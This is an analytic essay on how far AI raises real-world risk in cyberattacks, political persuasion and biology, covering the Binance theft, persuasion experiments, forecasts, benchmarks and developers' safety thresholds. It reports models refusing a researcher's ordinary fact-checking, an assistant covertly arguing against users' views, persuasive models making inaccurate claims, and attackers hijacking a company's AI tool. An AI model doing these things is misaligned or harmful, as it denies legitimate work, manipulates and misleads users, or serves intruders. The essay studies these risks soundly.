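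Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they would normally lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but not to change their goals.

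In terms of the chain formula, AI seems to have first affected real attacks by increasing the number of attempts, with little change in what an attacker could do in principle. Measuring uplift as the success rate on a single task would miss much of this effect.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). AI played a small part in a long operation. According to Binance's investigation, reported by Futurism in November, months of preparation included sham job interviews and ended in the misuse of an AI tool.

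The attackers used Binance's own AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this account, AI mattered because the attackers could turn the victim's tool against it. A company that gives an AI tool wide access to its systems gives intruders something to take over, even if they have no advanced model themselves.

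The Binance theft shows that much of the effort behind a very large theft can lie outside the steps that a cyber range measures. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in less than a day. The people who robbed Binance spent months choosing and deceiving particular individuals, and would presumably still have needed that time if an agent had done all the typing. But one theft can't show how most attacks work, and Binance had an interest in presenting its attackers as patient and skilled.

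### What a cyber force needs

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets examines why states struggle to build military cyber forces. Many have announced a cyber command, but he argues that few appreciate how much time and money an effective one takes. He divides the requirements into people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of flaws), tools, infrastructure and organisation.

Smeets considers people the most important of these. A cyber force needs developers, testers, system administrators, intelligence analysts and lawyers as well as hackers. Exploits get most of the public attention, but buying a stock of them isn't enough, because people have to fit them to a target and keep them working as the target changes. Smeets counts places to practise, such as cyber ranges, as infrastructure, along with the systems from which a force runs its operations. His argument about people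 is close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of biological weapons programmes, in which money and technology achieved little without people who could work together.

Smeets wrote before capable agents existed, and results from 2026 weaken part of his argument. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws, and on Zero Energy the models made their own tools. In both cases, a model did technical work that a state would previously have had to recruit and train specialists to do. A small force with such a model may need fewer specialists. It may also lose less when an experienced member leaves, since it can run another copy of the model.

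The rest of the argument holds up better. An agent can attack the network it has been given, but someone has to decide which network matters, learn enough about the organisation behind it and judge what a successful attack would achieve. A military force usually has to affect a particular target at a particular time, perhaps in coordination with other operations, and without damaging systems it wants to leave alone. AISI's agents had none of these constraints. They had one narrow goal, a network that did not change and as much time as their budget allowed.

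Criminals need less of what Smeets describes, because they can attack whoever is vulnerable at the time and don't need military lawyers or a coordinated campaign. His account of why states struggle was therefore never a good reason to expect criminals to struggle as much. The NCSC's autumn reports fit this difference. Organisations in several sectors reported that ordinary criminals or other hostile groups had attacked them using cheap models and widely available software, and had succeeded by exploiting familiar weaknesses.

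No one yet knows how much a model could shorten the path to a working cyber force. AISI's tests on Zero Energy measured agents working alone, though AISI notes that a person steering the agent might improve the results. The tests did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, let alone a team that has to choose targets and coordinate its work.

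## Persuasion: writing the message and reaching the audience

A language model needs no laboratory, network access or manual skill to write a persuasive message, and the text itself is the act. But readers, unlike computers, can ignore a message, distrust it, forget it or hear the opposite from someone else.

### People reached and minds changed

A simple product estimates how many people a message leads to act differently:

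people moved = N × a × c × d

N is the number of people the message reaches, and a is the share of them who attend to it. Together they make up the intended audience's exposure to the message. c is the average change in attitude among those who attend to it, and d is the share of that change that lasts and affects behaviour.

Suppose a town is about to vote on building a swimming pool. The pool's supporters can send 20,000 residents either a leaflet or an invitation to talk with a chatbot. These figures are invented:

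| | Leaflet | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Residents reached | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share who attend | 30% | 1% |
| Average change in support, in percentage points | 1 | 10 |
| Share of the change that lasts and affects the vote | 20% | 20% |
| Votes gained | 12 | 4 |

The chatbot is ten times as persuasive as the leaflet but gains a third as many votes. Making it twice as persuasive would add four votes, while getting 5% of residents to talk to it would add 16. Even if it persuaded everyone who talked to it, it would gain no more than 200 votes, because only 200 people accept the invitation.

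The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that messages differ more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An average message with a huge audience therefore usually has more effect than a very persuasive one with a typical audience.

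### What makes a model persuasive

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only c, the change in attitude among people who attend. One of the largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 language models try to persuade them on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

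The average persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. Talking was 41% to 52% more effective than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues then measured how much each of several changes added:

| Change | Added effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
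| Open models: a second model picks the most promising of several draft replies | 2.32 |
| Open models: further training on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

These results help show whether persuasive power comes with general ability or needs targeted training. General ability clearly contributes. Among open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.83 points of persuasion. But among models that companies had given their own final training, size had no reliable effect. The newer GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which outsiders believe are both much larger.

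Targeted work can also make up for a model's small size. A small open model with 8 billion parameters shifted people's views by about 6 points after ordinary conversational training. When a second model chose among its drafts, it reached about 9 points, matching the older GPT-4o. Models seem to gain basic persuasiveness by learning to write and converse, much as they pick up specialist facts from general text, and a modest amount of extra work raises it by half. A government that restricted only the largest models would not prevent this.

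Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give general capability more credit for persuasiveness. They tested seven models released in 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, conversations with a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a person arguing for it. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found older models no better than campaign advertisements, and Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to recent gains in general capability. That is plausible, but they didn't vary capability separately from the other differences between models. Grok 4, which they cite as an example of the recent leap in general test scores, was the least persuasive model in the first experiment.

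### Facts, false claims and personal details

In the *Science* study, the models that made the most factual claims were generally the most persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions tested. Models that appealed to a person's moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive.

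Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Fact-checkers and a model with web search judged 81% of the claims accurate overall, but when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

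Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that produces many claims quickly gets more of them wrong, and the reader doesn't notice. The advantage of factual claims may also depend on the model. When Chen, Kalla and Le gave their models the same instruction to use information, GPT-4.1 became considerably less persuasive.

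Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of giving models personal information about the participant, and none added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from tailoring either. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, which conflicts with the larger *Science* study. The fear that AI will find each voter's weak spot therefore has little support so far, at least for political arguments in text.

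### Voters, debaters and canvassers

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about obscure policies, so a team including David Rand tested chatbots on voters during three election campaigns. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the same candidate and shifted opponents' views more. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opponents moved by up to ten points.

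Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them wary, but they had also agreed to listen. Chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

Models have also beaten expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Although the debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses, the models moved people 4.6 points further. The models also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising company by 5.9 points.

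The models won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made a model write short replies at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The model's advantage therefore depends on a reader willing to read several long messages, and the researchers paid the readers in these experiments to do so.

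### Lasting effects and action

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with experts, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in the last weeks of a campaign is therefore far more likely to affect a vote than one held months earlier.

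A change of mind also has to lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a chatbot tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was significant. The factual approach was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures.

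A possible reason is that attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. This is a problem for the product formula, which treats action as a share of attitude change. A model can mobilise people without changing their minds, and a forecast based only on c would miss that. Signing a petition takes a minute, though, so the result is weaker evidence about harder actions.

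### An audience that can look away

Outside an experiment, people are free to ignore a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how many would talk to one anyway. They advertised chatbot conversations on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot.

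From these trials and others, the researchers estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertising. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that an advertisement has only 1% of the effect in real life that it has in a survey, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest figure that any of the 12 experts they consulted gave, and the median was 14%. At 14%, video advertising would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

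Field research supports steeply discounting the persuasive effects measured in surveys. Kalla and Broockman (2018), which the researchers cite for their low figure, found minimal persuasive effects from campaign contact in American general elections across 49 field experiments. Voters in a general election hear from both sides for months, and many have already decided, whereas a survey participant usually hears one side of an unfamiliar issue and gives an opinion a minute later.

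Campaigns have nevertheless begun to use conversational AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that they were trying AI text messages before the November midterm elections, partly to learn what voters thought and sometimes to persuade them. One supplier told WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. If those figures are right, 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted have a long conversation, which is close to the rate for the advertisements. The supplier benefits from making the service sound popular, so the true rate may be lower.

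A campaign's use of AI does not show that the AI persuaded voters. Wisconsin Public Radio describes a chatbot that texted undecided voters for Chris Taylor, who then won a seat on the state's supreme court. She might have won without it, and a single race has no comparison group. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that advertisers had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. That figure does not measure how many people watched the advertisements or changed their vote. Advertisers still have to buy airtime even when AI makes an advertisement cheaper to produce.

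Covert influence operations, which spread propaganda through fake accounts, also struggle to find an audience. In 2024 OpenAI described five such operations that had used its models, and reported no sign that the models had meaningfully increased their reach. These were early cases, and the report covered only operations that OpenAI caught. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some operations now reportedly use AI to hold conversations with people. That could make each contact more persuasive, but an operation still has to get strangers to reply.

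### Chatbots that people already use

Some chatbots already have an audience. About half of American adults use one, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). A company that quietly set its chatbot to favour one side would have the attention of millions of people, and often their trust.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant similar to commercial ones and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In one group, the assistant argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone)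 whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end, like those in survey experiments.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

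The 95% confidence interval for the first effect on attitudes runs from about zero to 0.069, so the effect is small even at the upper end. The one-point change in the vote was not statistically significant.

Exposure explains part of the tenfold difference. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to work and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics for everyone, but 40% of the group still never encountered it.

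Adjusting for low exposure doubles the estimated effect to 0.068 among people who received an argument because of their assignment. That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so something besides low exposure accounts for the rest of the difference.

For one thing, the hidden arguments were much shorter. In a typical conversation, the sentences mentioning basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. Timing also mattered, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while most of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to bring up basic income in the last 24 hours, the effect of being in the hidden-persuasion group was 0.099. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the subgroup depends on what people chose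 to talk about.

Weak models are an unlikely explanation, because in a separate survey the same two models moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation.

Hidden persuasion also made people slightly more likely to consider the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study, although they didn't use it less during the eight weeks. A company could have its assistant argue more often and at greater length, but users and outside auditors would then notice the persuasion more easily.

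One field experiment on one issue can't settle the matter. The subject was unfamiliar and open to persuasion, which would tend to make the effect larger than in a heated election. But the researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and didn't train the models to persuade. They also point out that even a very small effect could matter in a close election. A one-point change, if real, would reverse a half-point win.

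A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade when users raise politics themselves, because they have chosen the subject and want an answer. But people who bring up politics tend to follow it closely, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These shares are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a week, 0.51% would be 510,000 conversations.

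### Trust and repetition

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, hold their users' attention better than general assistants do. Their users return every day and may tell them things they tell nobody else. Chen, Kalla and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and grow attached. None of the experiments above tested a companion, so the size of any increase is unknown. In the field experiment, the effect was 0.060 among people who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 among those who didn't, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

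It is also uncertain whether the effects of repeated persuasion add up. In the field experiment, people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect either. These results differ from the usual view of partisan media, described in *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), that the effect of a single exposure fades quickly but repeated exposures accumulate.

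Repetition can backfire. Researchers at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People who respected scientific authority found the messages easier to read over time and became more supportive of action, while those who distrusted it found them more tiring and became less supportive. A companion that kept returning to politics might similarly tire its users, particularly those it most needed to convince.

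### Rival messages and single targets

If both sides in an election use equally persuasive models, their efforts may largely cancel out. In the swimming pool example, opponents with the same chatbot and the same response rate would win back about four votes. In their paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because a supplier can decide which positions its model will argue for. A hidden instruction in a popular assistant would be particularly hard to counter, because the other side wouldn't know about it.

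Low response rates matter much less when a harm requires persuading only one person or a few. A thief may have to deceive only a single employee, and a fraudster can live off a few victims. If 0.9% of people reply, an election campaign has lost almost its whole audience, but a fraudster who contacts 10,000 people has 90 conversations to work with. A model can hold all 90 at once, which a person working alone could not. Studies of political opinion therefore provide little evidence about fraud, where keeping up many conversations used to be a large part of the difficulty.

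## How well tests and experts predict real performance

Using a study of political opinion to forecast fraud is one example of a general problem, which is applying evidence from one domain to a distant one. Experts in the Active Site trial recorded their predictions before they saw the results, which allows an unusual check on how well they judge that distance.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

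In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete the three core tasks. The trial's planners had made their own assumptions when deciding how many participants to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
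|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists know this kind of work best, yet the success rates they predicted were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the ratio between their two median predictions was the smallest of any group's, and close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated by pooling all the tasks, so their main mistake was overrating novices rather than models. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

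The planners based their figures on expert consultation and pilot tests, but the figures were still far too high. Under the chain formula, moderately misjudging each task can produce an error this large. If the three tasks were independent and equally hard, the planners' 18.8% would correspond to a 57% chance of success at each task, and the actual 6.6% to a 40% chance. An error of 17 percentage points per task makes the forecast for the whole sequence almost three times the actual rate.

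Experts were also too pessimistic about one task, cell culture. Hong and colleagues report that novices in the internet group did much better at it than anyone had anticipated, even though it relies on tacit knowledge. Correcting all the forecasts for optimism would therefore not have fixed them, because the experts misjudged which parts of the work would be hard as well as how hard the whole would be.

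Part of the error may have nothing to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The range of answers also became much narrower, but the trial's results may not be the only reason, because the forecasters had seen one another's estimates by then.

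The forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They gave these figures before Rodriguez and colleagues found that wrong advice, which newer models might avoid, had caused many of the failures in one task. If that finding holds for the other tasks, the forecasters may have overcorrected.

### Why written tests can overstate

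By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes as 322 multiple-choice questions, developed with 57 virologists and often including images. The questions deal with practical problems, but an expert has already noticed each problem, described it in the right terms and selected any relevant picture.

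A novice has to describe a problem well before a model can help, and then has to recognise and apply a good answer. Suppose a novice describes a problem well enough half the time, the model then answers correctly 90% of the time, and the novice accepts and correctly applies 60% of the correct answers. The novice would solve 27% of the problems, and a better model that answers correctly 99% of the time would raise this only to about 30%. A written test measures only the model's answers, and a test of short questions also leaves out the work of keeping a project on course for weeks.

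High scores have become less informative as more models achieve them. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many biology tasks no longer help distinguish between models. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks, so rising scores on those tasks still deserve attention.

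Passing an easy test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose, for example, that one new model in five could substantially help novices do harm, and every such model passes a certain written test. If only 10% of the other models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 71%. If 80% of the others pass, it raises the chance only to 24%. In both cases, a fail rules out the danger. METR explains that companies used fails on such tests to rule out danger until recently, but lost that reassurance when models overtook the experts.

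*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers to examine what evaluations of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, a data scientist who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, ran into one source of that gap himself. When he asked AI agents to check the facts in his manuscript, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, and he went back to checking by hand. Evaluators often remove such refusals when they test models.

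Performance on one written task can even be a poor guide to performance on another. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost three times the expert baseline on the virology test. OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to explore whether the model could suggest new biological threats, using short, open-ended prompts and a version without safeguards. Turner quotes their verdict, which was that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts creatively. Two experts can't explore everything a model might do, but their finding is a reason not to treat the virology score as a measure of general biological ability.

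Developers can make written tests more realistic. Another OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. Because the results are unpublished, the model can't have memorised them. However, 21 results is a small sample, and predicting an experiment's result is different from performing the experiment.

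### Why trials can understate

A laboratory trial measures practical results directly, but only for the models and users it included. The participants in Active Site's trial had little training in using AI, and companies had released newer models by the time the paper appeared. METR says that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

The participants also used very little computing compared with an agent. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, whereas AISI allowed its agents 100 million for a single attempt on a simulated network. More tokens might have allowed more careful checking of plans.

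Other conditions, such as the stocked laboratory, made success easier than it would be in a complete project. METR says it is unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects, and wants future studies to investigate this.

### A parallel from software development

METR has also tested AI on experts doing harmless work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing errors and adding features. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The researchers then calculated the change in working time:

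S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1.

A negative figure means that AI saved time.

| | Change in working time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the study | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

AI made the programmers slower, but they finished the study believing it had made them faster. The confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but it excludes the time savings that everyone expected. People's impressions of how much a model helped them are therefore weak evidence of uplift. This applies to biologists too, including the experts who told Anthropic that Claude Mythos Preview saved them meaningful time.

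Earlier experiments with artificial programming tasks found time savings of 21% and 56%. In one, programmers wrote a simple web server that only had to pass a set of automatic checks. Becker and colleagues point out that most programming is nothing like this, and that the models had probably seen many similar servers in training. Their own participants worked on projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high, often unwritten standards. Like the tractor specialist in the engine example, these programmers already knew most of what an adviser could offer.

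The result did not stay true for long. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither saving was statistically significant, but METR believes the true effect was probably larger, because the study was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI.

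Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task took.

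Biology trials could develop the same problem as people get used to working with AI models. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools to study. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, but a trial with more such people would underestimate uplift because the comparison group would also get some help from AI. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and designs in which each person works either always or never with AI.

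### What the developers' thresholds require

The leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out which model abilities would oblige them to add protections. The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons depend on who the model would help. The OpenAI wording below comes from *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and the Anthropic wording from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

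| Threshold | Who the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High", for known threats | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, for known types of weapon | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | No stated date |
| Anthropic, for new types of weapon | A well-funded team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |

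Active Site's participants, mostly undergraduates in scientific subjects, were similar to the novices in the first two rows. But the trial tested only part of what the thresholds describe. It covered separate laboratory tasks, while Anthropic's threshold includes obtaining and using a weapon. No public laboratory trial covers the kind of team in the last row. Anthropic (2026) says it revised that threshold in May 2026 to match the danger more closely.

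Neither company requires a laboratory trial before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine this, and that developers should instead make a strong argument that their model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in a Risk Report, which must cover test results, other evidence, safeguards and the remaining risk.

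This flexibility lets Anthropic add protections without waiting for a trial, but it also lets the company decide that a model is safe without one. The chief executive and another senior official normally make the final decision. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, or if a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out significant information.

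OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to use. OpenAI needed only expert assessments and a few days of internal tests to make its August decision about Astra's cyber ability.

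A quick decision is easier to defend in computer security than in biology, because the security tests involve carrying out attacks. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber attacks includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", which is close to what AISI measured on Zero Energy. OpenAI's biological threshold concerns help given to a person, and a written test doesn't measure what that person does next.

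Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs early-warning tests, then a broader assessment of the risks, the model's abilities and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also adds some protections before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026 it introduced another category, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. Like the other two companies, it does not require hands-on laboratory results.

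### Thresholds for persuasion

The three companies disagree more about persuasion than about biology. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers persuasion, and Anthropic addresses harms outside the policy through its usage rules and its research on social effects. Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

OpenAI included a persuasion category in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but dropped it from the second, saying that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this argument. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI still had a responsibility to address it. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation as part of meeting specific regulatory obligations.

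The old category would have been a poor guide to danger anyway, because it left out how many people a model reached. To reach its Critical level, a model had to be able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A chatbot that reached 50 million voters and changed one vote in a thousand would change 50,000 votes and still fall far short of that level. A useful threshold for persuasion would have to account for a product's audience as well as the model's skill, so the same model could be above the threshold in one product and below it in another.

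### Acting before the physical evidence arrives

Supporters of precaution can point out that written tests are the only evidence available in time for a decision. OpenAI reached its decision about Astra in days, while the Active Site trial took more than a year to set up. Safeguards also take a long time to build, so METR advises companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. Using them early also gives a company time to fix any that block too many legitimate questions.

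The possible losses are large enough to justify acting on weak evidence. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. The median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. By the definition of such an outbreak, that increase of 0.4 percentage points means at least 400 more expected deaths or $4 billion more in expected damage. The forecasters may be far off, but preventing even a tenth of that loss would justify considerable inconvenience.

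According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, RAND's 2025 paper also makes a historical argument, with a chapter on Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no real scientific training but learned from the internet how to build a bomb. His case proves that a determined novice can sometimes carry out what he has read, but not how often this happens, since those who tried and gave up leave few records. He also did it without a language model, which limits what his case can show about novices who have one.

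In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found that studies of the subject were at an early stage and often speculative, or had weak or poorly explained methods. They concluded that the language models and biological AI tools of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for more rigorous research. Their conclusion about those models is now out of date, but better methods are still needed. Experts who had seen the models' scores on written tests later overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory.

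Precaution also has drawbacks. Refusals slow down legitimate research, as Turner found while writing about the risks they are meant to reduce. The calculation of expected deaths could also justify restricting almost anything, including search engines, unless someone measures how much danger the restriction would remove, which requires a comparison with people who lack the model.

A company needs less evidence for a decision it can reverse. If it controls access to its model, it can add safeguards based on a written test and relax them if a trial finds little uplift. The claim that a high-scoring model is safe because novices lack practical skill needs stronger evidence, since the written test doesn't measure that skill. That evidence also has to be recent, because the programmers' results changed within a year.

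METR's proposal to run trials every six months, and rely on faster tests in between, depends on a company being able to tighten safeguards after release. A company that publishes its model's weights can't do this because it can't recall the copies, so any trial of such a model has to come before release.
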